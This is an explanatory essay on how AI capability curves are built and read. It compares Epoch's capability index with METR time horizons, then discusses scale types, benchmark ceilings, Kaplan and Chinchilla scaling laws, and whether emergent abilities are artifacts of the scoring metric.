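# Is AI capability a single quantity that rises along a smooth curve?

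## What a capability curve plots

A capability curve plots the performance of AI models against time or the resources used to build them. Companies, forecasters and governments use these curves to judge how fast AI is improving and to guess what comes next. The vertical axis usually shows one number per model, and people tend to read that number as the amount of capability the model has.

Two of the best-known charts of AI progress show the same models improving along very different curves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From September 2024 to the summer of 2026, the best score rose in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance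 of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. That is roughly sevenfold growth a year, which curves sharply upwards on an ordinary axis.

| Model | Released | ECI (Epoch AI) | Time horizon in minutes (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 |
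| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 |

The step from GPT-4 to o3 is 21 points on the index and the step from o3 to Opus 4.5 is 3 points, so the earlier step is about seven times as large. Measured in minutes, the later step is larger, at 199 compared with 118.

Most of this disagreement comes from the spacing of the vertical axis, which the test results don't determine. On a logarithmic axis every doubling takes up the same height, so steady doubling looks like a straight line. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's figures for this reason when it compares them with other measures. The step from GPT-4 to o3 is 5.1 doublings and the step from o3 to Opus 4.5 is 1.4, so the two charts now agree about which step was larger, though still not about how much larger.

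Respacing an axis cannot remove every difference between the two charts. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have the same ECI but different time horizons, and stretching an axis cannot separate two models with the same score. The difference in time horizons may be noise, since METR's error ranges for the two models (117 to 480 minutes and 170 to 729 minutes) overlap heavily, and METR corrected a mistake in its calculations a few weeks after publishing these figures. Alternatively, the two charts may measure somewhat different abilities.

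### What goes on the axes

A model here is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the process of adjusting them. A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, then an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Training compute, or just compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

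The horizontal axis of a capability curve usually shows time, compute or model size, and the choice affects the curve's shape. In February 2023, Meta AI released four LLaMA models on the same day, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Epoch AI scores them at 96, 100, 107 and 110. These scores form a rising curve when plotted against size, but a vertical line when plotted against release date. Fourteen months later, Meta AI released a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that scores 116, higher than the LLaMA model eight times its size. The error ranges of those two scores overlap, but the data contain many similar cases. A curve against size therefore describes one method of building models, while a curve against time combines the effects of larger models, more data, better methods and companies' decisions about when to release.

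The horizontal axis may be logarithmic too, and it nearly always is when it shows compute. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size requires, say, ten times as much compute as the one before. Readers can easily mistake this for steady progress in which each gain takes the same amount of compute.

Of the measures plotted on the vertical axis, loss is the closest to the training process. It is the average error of a model's next-token predictions. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3. Lower loss is better, so a loss curve falls as the model improves.

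Most people care more about whether a model can answer law questions or repair software than about how well it predicts the next token. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An index such as the ECI infers a single number from the results of many benchmarks.

Every benchmark is a selection of tasks, and a different selection can give a different curve. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, though the two trends also use slightly different sets of models.

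### Floors, ceilings and the logistic curve

No model can score below zero or above 100%, so a curve of benchmark scores has to flatten at both ends. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where *p* is the chance of success and *x* is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the task. At *x* = −4 the chance is 2%. At −2 it is 12%, at 0 it is 50%, at 2 it is 88% and at 4 it is 98%. The four steps in *x* are equal, yet they add 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points.

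A model family that improved at a constant rate in *x* would thus appear to stall, then improve quickly, then level off. The floor on a four-option multiple-choice test is 25%, the average score from random guessing. Faulty questions can lower the ceiling below 100%.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. This happened to MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, and in early 2025 its lead author helped produce a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the second test is clearly harder, but that it is difficult to say by how much, so scores from the two tests cannot simply be joined into one curve.

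Time horizons have no percentage ceiling, but measuring them requires long tasks, which run out as models improve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that METR's collection had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November 2026 it added much longer tasks.

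The lower left of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential. From *x* = −6 to −5 the chance of success multiplies by about 2.7, as it does again from −5 to −4, and you can't tell from that stretch how high the ceiling is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to the growth of time horizons, because with no slowdown in the data, tiny differences between points would greatly change the predicted ceiling. In METR's data up to March 2025, an exponential also fitted much better than a straight line. The argument is sound for the data so far, but it doesn't settle whether growth will slow later.

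### What the numbers on the axis permit

Whether a curve is speeding up depends on the type of scale on its vertical axis. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so a four-metre rope is twice as long as a two-metre one.

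Exam marks are a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but not for measuring ability. Suppose Ana gets 6 out of 10 in a maths exam and Ben gets 4, and Ana's six correct answers include all four of Ben's. Ana's mark is 50% higher, but this doesn't show that she is 50% better at maths, because changing the questions changes the percentage even when neither pupil's ability changes. If the examiner adds ten easy questions that both can answer, the marks become 16 and 14, and Ana's is about 14% higher. If the examiner instead replaces the four questions that both solved with four that neither can solve, the marks become 2 and 0, and no percentage describes the gap.

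Differences in marks depend on the choice of questions, just as ratios do. Ana leads by two marks because the examiner set two questions that she can answer and Ben can't. With five such questions, she would lead by five. Only their order stays the same when the questions change, and that assumes Ana can do everything Ben can. If Ana were good at algebra and Ben at geometry, the examiner could decide who came first by choosing the questions.

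The same limits apply to AI charts. The ECI has no true zero, and its unit is a convention. Epoch AI put the pace of the leading models at about 0.6 units a year on an earlier version of the scale, and puts it at 14 points a year on the current one. This rescaling is harmless, like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The spacing between scores matters more. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning and by 14 among reasoning models. Calling this an acceleration of capability requires assuming that a point near 150 represents as much improvement as a point near 130.

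Minutes form a ratio scale of time, not of capability. If minutes measured capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to about twelve in less than three months, would be larger than all previous AI progress combined. On the ECI the same step is 5 points, compared with 24 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Counting in doublings or tenfold steps avoids this absurd result, but equal steps may still not represent equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and used the data to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

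### Smoothness, number of axes and distance

People who argue about capability curves often treat three separate questions as one: whether the curve is smooth, whether one axis can represent many abilities, and whether distances along that axis mean anything. Answering one does not settle the others, as some hypothetical cases show.

Whether a score rises smoothly is independent of whether it measures a single ability. If a test has a hundred questions, each testing a skill unrelated to the others, and a developer teaches its model ten more of these skills every year, the model's score rises in a straight line (10, 20, 30), even though the test measures no general ability. A device that only stores digits has a single ability, measurable on a ratio scale. If its engineers fit a bigger chip every third year, its capacity rises in jumps (8, 8, 8, then 16 digits).

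Suppose a chess program improves a little with each release, and a chart plots its version number over time. The chart puts the versions on one axis in the right order, and it is smooth if releases come monthly. But the distance between versions 7 and 9 reflects only the number of releases, and the program could have improved by any amount between them. A warehouse robot's top speed in metres per second and maximum load in kilograms, by contrast, are both excellent measurements with meaningful distances, but there is no correct way to combine them into one figure for how good the robot is.

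Real models show some of this unevenness. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays that some capabilities were still growing exponentially while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single rising line would not show these differences. Still, a strong student can have a weak subject, and a gap between coding and judgment is likewise compatible with one broad ability that helps with both.

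Some researchers think performance on useful tasks improves about as predictably as loss does. Others think certain abilities are emergent, meaning scores stay near chance as models grow and then rise sharply.

Two accounts of why scores on different benchmarks rise together bear on whether AI capability is one quantity or several. In the shared-ability account, the main reason is that one underlying ability improves, while in the coverage account it is that developers train models on more and more kinds of task.

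Some analysts treat ECI points, or doublings of the time horizon, as roughly equal units of progress. Others trust the order of the models but regard the spacing between them as a product of the method. A few doubt that capability is a quantity at all.

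## Training loss: the curve that scaling laws describe

Loss has the most regular curve of the measures that people plot. When researchers train a series of increasingly large models in the same way and plot the final losses, the points usually lie close to a curve described by a short formula, called a scaling law. The formula is normally a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If doubling the data cuts the error by 10%, the next doubling cuts the remaining error by 10% too. A power law looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and its exponent is the slope of that line.

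### From data curves to compute budgets

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported that error falls as a power law of the amount of training data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team, at Baidu Research, trained models on portions of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and measured the error on examples held back from training. Theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. The measured exponents mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35, so doubling the data usually cut the error by 5% to 22%. Better model designs lowered the error at every dataset size but did not change the exponent. The power law does not hold at the extremes, because a model with very little data can only guess, and a model with enough data reaches errors that more data will not remove.

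*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) extended this to model size and compute. The researchers trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Their formulas included no minimum loss above zero, though they noted that loss would have to level off before it reached zero.

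Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and they described the final losses with a formula that is now the standard one:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. For example, many different names could follow "my sister's name is". The term with *N* is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. The constants *E*, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* come from fitting the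 formula to data.

### How much loss a tenfold increase in compute removes

The compute needed for training is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, because each parameter takes part in about six operations for each token. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to trade size against data. Making the model 1% larger shrinks the size term by about *α*%, but it leaves about 1% fewer tokens, and that raises the data term by about *β*%. At the best size the two effects cancel:

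$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Replacing *D* with *C*/6*N* and solving for *N* gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad L_{\text{opt}} - E \propto C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

So if the developer always splits the budget in the best way, reducible loss is itself a power law in compute.

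For numbers, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted Hoffmann's formula at Epoch AI and obtained *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. These constants make the exponent for reducible loss −0.178. Since 10 to the power −0.178 is 0.66, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. The formula then gives the following values:

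| Compute (operations) | Best size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Loss | Removed by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²¹ | 7.0 billion | 144 billion | 2.172 | |
| 6 × 10²² | 23 billion | 441 billion | 2.053 | 0.119 |
| 6 × 10²³ | 74 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.973 | 0.079 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 782 billion | 12.8 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |

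These changes are small. Increasing training compute from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁴ operations raises the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%. If the loss reached its floor, that probability would be 16.2%.

The compute needed for equal reductions in loss also grows very quickly. That step lowers the loss by 0.053 with ten times the compute. Lowering it by another 0.053 would take a further 53 times as much, and a third reduction of the same size is impossible because only 0.051 would remain above the floor. In a power law, cutting the reducible loss by a given proportion always takes the same multiple of compute. Halving it takes about 49 times as much, whether the loss starts high or low.

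### Why two teams gave opposite advice

Kaplan and colleagues had told developers to put most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 3.2 times as much of each. The best model size grows as compute *C* to the power 0.73 in Kaplan's law and about 0.50 in Hoffmann's. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be 155 times larger under Kaplan's law and 32 times larger under Hoffmann's.

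Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied collection. The difference was in the direction the formula predicted, though the comparison covers only two large runs and Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained some of the test text.

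Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the laws differed because of how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls how far the algorithm moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower this rate during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before reaching the low rates that would have improved their final loss.

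Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing after another, over more than 900 training runs. On a large dataset of web text, the exponent for model size moved as follows:

| Change to the experiment | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 |
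| Count the operations in the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Use a constant learning rate, and tune the settings for each model size | 0.497 |

Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates, lowered it to 0.73. The last layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for every token in its vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, which changes the slope of the fitted line. Kaplan's warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, lasted so long that small models should have finished training before it ended. Hoffmann's explanation was that the learning-rate schedules differed, but matching them moved the exponent by only 0.03.

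Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost without experiments. They used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial losses for models of the sizes Kaplan had trained, left vocabulary-related parameters out of the count as Kaplan had, and fitted a power law to the result. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models as a check. The exponent for these models was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary-related ones.

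The same exercise explains most of a second disagreement, over how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan's exponent of −0.057 and Hoffmann's of −0.178 are not directly comparable, because Kaplan's formula describes total loss and Hoffmann's describes loss above the floor. When Pearce and Song fitted a formula without a floor to the artificial losses, they obtained an exponent of −0.069, close to Kaplan's.

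The two teams had therefore been studying much the same curve, which is evidence that loss is regular. But a fitted exponent is not a universal constant, since it can change by half depending on which parameters the researchers count.

### How firmly the data fix the formula

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues reported were wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the reported formula fitted them badly. It implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla and their two other methods of analysis supported 20. The paper had rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to distort predictions for large datasets, and the fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The early stop also produced error ranges so narrow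 that they would normally require about 600,000 training runs. The refitted formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter. Under the refitted constants, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, compared with nearly 90 times under the original ones.

Later checks have mostly upheld the ratio of 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's reported parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula. When they refitted the law with corrected counts, the constants and the ratio changed little. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that a popular shortcut, fitting a parabola to the losses of different-sized models at one compute budget, is biased even on artificial data with no noise. They estimate that for Meta's Llama 3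 the bias would waste about $1.4 million of compute, or 6.5% of the training budget.

The exact form of the law is less certain than the ratio. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a curve to Hoffmann's best run at each of seven compute budgets, fixing the exponent for compute at −1/6 and putting the floor at 1.76. This curve and one with an exponent of −0.178 and a floor of 1.82 both fit almost perfectly, so the data can't be used to choose between them. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), general-purpose regression methods with no built-in formula fit Hoffmann's data better than the standard formula does, and they lead to roughly the same recommended split of compute. The surface seems to be smooth, and the formula seems to approximate it well.

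The approximation can fail when training text is limited. Because the formula adds the size term to the data term, it implies that having less text raises loss by the same amount for small and large models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters many times over on the same few hundred million tokens, and loss increased more for the larger models. This matters more as developers run short of new text. Small errors in the constants also matter when text is limited. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), refitting the basic law reverses an earlier recommendation to use spare compute to repeat the data rather than to train a larger model.

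*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more flexible formula, in which the line can bend and even turn upwards when a model overfits its data. Extra constants always make a formula easier to fit, but this one predicted points left out of the fit considerably better than the standard formula did.

### Lowest loss and typical loss

The smooth curve describes the best models at each size, not the average ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference is. Before training a model, a developer chooses its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many random combinations of these settings and fitted the scaling law to the best result at each scale. They then tested the law on models of up to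 268 million parameters.

With 4 combinations per scale, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Few researchers search nearly that widely, which may be why many had concluded that scaling laws break down in small models.

Small models need the wide search because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one good combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. Someone who tries only four will get a good result at some scales and a poor one at others, so the points will scatter.

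Lourie and colleagues treat the absence of a scaling law as a sign that the tuning, the model or the code is at fault, and Porian and colleagues likewise regard a predictable trend as a sign of good settings. This reasoning risks circularity, because if every point off the line counts as badly tuned, no result could refute the law. The law remains testable because researchers choose settings by lowest loss, not by closeness to the line, and the line then predicts runs outside the fit. Porian and colleagues trained one model with about three times the compute of any run in their fit, and its loss fell on the trend.

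Much longer extrapolations are less reliable. When Lourie and colleagues estimated the law repeatedly from separate sets of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but implied widely different floors. In a comparison of two ways of arranging a model's layers, one design eventually overtook the other in the extrapolation when each had its own fitted floor, but not when they shared one.

The gap between best and typical results also limits how well the law describes the models people use, because developers often depart from the best split between model size and data on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter minimises only training loss for a fixed training budget, and many developers train a small model for far longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards. A chart of released models over time mixes many methods and so crosses many scaling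 curves, and it may not be smooth even though each curve is.

### What loss measures

Loss is a better-defined quantity than a benchmark score. It has a true zero, where the model would predict every token with certainty, and a unit. The unit is the nat when loss is calculated with natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. The loss in bits is roughly the number of bits per token that a program needs to compress the text using the model's predictions. Loss is therefore a ratio scale for how well a model predicts a particular text.

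The value of the loss, however, depends on the text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) estimates the level at which a model's loss would settle. For the open model OLMo, this is 2.20 nats per token on Wikipedia, 2.40 on general web text and 3.28 on poetry. The unit can also affect comparisons between models. On the web text, a model called DCLM settles at 2.70 nats per token, which looks clearly worse than OLMo, but in bits per character the two are about level, at 0.71 and 0.72. This is because DCLM's tokens are longer on average, and a longer token contains more to predict. Kaplan and colleagues warned for this reason that some of their constants have no fundamental meaning. They also found that models' loss on other kinds of text was higher by a roughly constant amount, so the curve kept its shape.

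The floor is uncertain too, and any estimate of how much further loss can fall depends on it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models and estimates the floor at 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, reaches 0.638, which would leave only 0.044 bits per byte to gain. If the floor were 0.55, the remaining gain would be twice as large.

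### A law of prediction

The training loss curve has as good a claim to be a law as any curve in the field. It covers an enormous range of scales, and researchers have used it to predict the results of training runs correctly in advance. When researchers disagreed about it, they could find out why, and after the corrections several independent groups found an exponent for model size of 0.49 to 0.51. Researchers are also beginning to explain the curve. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calculates the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. One is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is available. Measurements with different kinds of model give the same rate, which suggests that it is a property of the text and not of the model.

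If that is right, the slope of the loss curve is largely a property of language. That fits the objection that scaling laws describe prediction and leave out capability. The laws cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict tokens. Porian and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the laws don't directly describe what a model can do. Most of the abilities people care about don't appear in models as small as the ones they studied.

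Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens matter little. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether an argument is correct, and a new model doubles the probability it gives to the right choice at those points. Its loss falls by only 0.0007, far less than the 0.053 drop from a tenfold increase in compute in the example above. Slightly better guesses about commas could lower the loss by the same 0.0007, so equal drops in loss need not bring equal improvements in anything a user would notice.

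Loss is a much better guide to ability when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design, and their own small models fit that pattern on several simple tests. But developers often change their data, and the relationship then no longer holds. A company that replaces some of its web pages with mathematics textbooks may well get a model that is worse at predicting web pages and better at mathematics. Kimi-K2-Base has a lower loss than the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on the text in that comparison (0.638 against 0.682 bits per byte), but this alone is very weak evidence about which model is more capable.

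## Whether smooth loss gives smooth task performance

A developer who can predict the loss of a planned model still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance while training compute rose a hundredfold or more, then climbed steeply, even though loss fell smoothly throughout. Some researchers think the models change abruptly when scores jump, while others think the models improve gradually but the scoring method doesn't register the early gains.

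### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They listed dozens of examples. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then jumped. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better.

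Flat results at small scale have misled experts. Even the largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, which had a similar design, with roughly eight times as much compute, and it beat chance.

Some techniques also help only above a certain scale. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Wei and colleagues cautioned that such thresholds are not fixed, since better training data can lower them.

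### How scoring can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. The model's chance of success is then *p*¹⁰.

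| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.99, an increase of less than a quarter, the score rises more than eightfold. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. The model in the first row solves about six problems in a thousand, so on a test of a hundred problems it will score zero more often than not.

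The same arithmetic connects scores to loss. A model with a loss of *ℓ* on each token of an answer gives the correct token a probability of *e*^(−*ℓ*), so it gets all *k* tokens right with probability

$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-k\ell}$$

Under a power law, loss halves each time compute grows by some fixed factor. If the loss per token on a ten-token answer starts at 0.5, repeated halving raises accuracy on the whole answer from 0.7% to 8%, 29%, 54% and 73%, even though the loss falls smoothly.

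Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect, because a model gets full credit for a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.30 to 0.49 leaves the score at 0, and raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score to 1. If the correct option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps. The Brier score avoids this by using the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option. Lower is better, and as the probability in this example rises from 0.30 to 0.49 to 0.51, the Brier score falls gradually from 0.49 to 0.26 to 0.24.

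Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, the same outputs that had shown a jump showed steady improvement with model size. With larger test sets, every model beat chance even when only fully correct answers counted. But they had only four model sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, a gap too wide to tell a steep slope from a sudden step.

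They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This percentage would be weaker evidence if most results in the collection used those two rules. Their comparison of LaMDA's scores is better evidence because it changed only the scoring. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly.

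The argument gives more reason to doubt that task scores are unpredictable than to doubt that they rise steeply. Someone who knows the accuracy per step can calculate the ten-step score in advance, but that score still rises steeply, and a small error in the per-step forecast becomes a larger error in the ten-step forecast. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 0.97 per step and the true figure is 0.95, they will predict a ten-step score of 0.74 when the actual score is 0.60.

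### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Wei and colleagues had already considered this account and called it "at best an incomplete explanation". They agreed that loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved even while scores were near chance, but they could not predict from this at what scale the scores would rise. Strict scoring of long answers also could not explain jumps on tasks where the model only has to choose a label.

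Later experiments found some jumps that a smoother score does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The Brier score had removed the jumps for LaMDA, so whether it removes them depends on the task.

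Whether a model acquires an ability can also depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters, among other things. They scored each model on a continuous measure, its loss on the worst token of each answer, but the results still fell into two clusters with few models in between. In such cases, the average over many runs might rise smoothly with model size even though each run either learns the skill or doesn't.

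*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported sharp transitions but not all. Researchers have also seen them in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings. However, much of that evidence comes from observing one model during training, and a sudden change during training does not necessarily lead to a sudden change between small and large finished models.

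A practical reply to Schaeffer's argument is that the strict score is often the one people care about. A program with one faulty line may not run, which makes the correct lines of little use. On a task of a hundred steps, a model that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 90% of the time. For the user, this is a large change in what the model can do, even if its per-step reliability improved gradually.

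### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Researchers usually forecast benchmark scores by fitting loss as a function of compute, then fitting the score as a function of loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the constants from such a fit apply only to the particular model and benchmark used.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second step works on 46 tasks from an earlier study. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy to read, showed no trend, or rose abruptly. The abrupt group includes S-shaped curves, which are smooth but hard to extrapolate from their flat beginnings, so the share of tasks that improve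 smoothly could be larger than 39%.

Researchers measure loss on a validation text, and the choice of text can reverse a comparison between models. Some of the models had trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. On CoQA, which tests how well a model answers questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better for a given loss when the validation text was C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was code. The CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. A model that has seen little code predicts code badly, which raises its loss on code but doesn't affect how well it answers CoQA's questions.

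Whether task scores follow a smooth trend also depends on the details of the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had trained different models and given them different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

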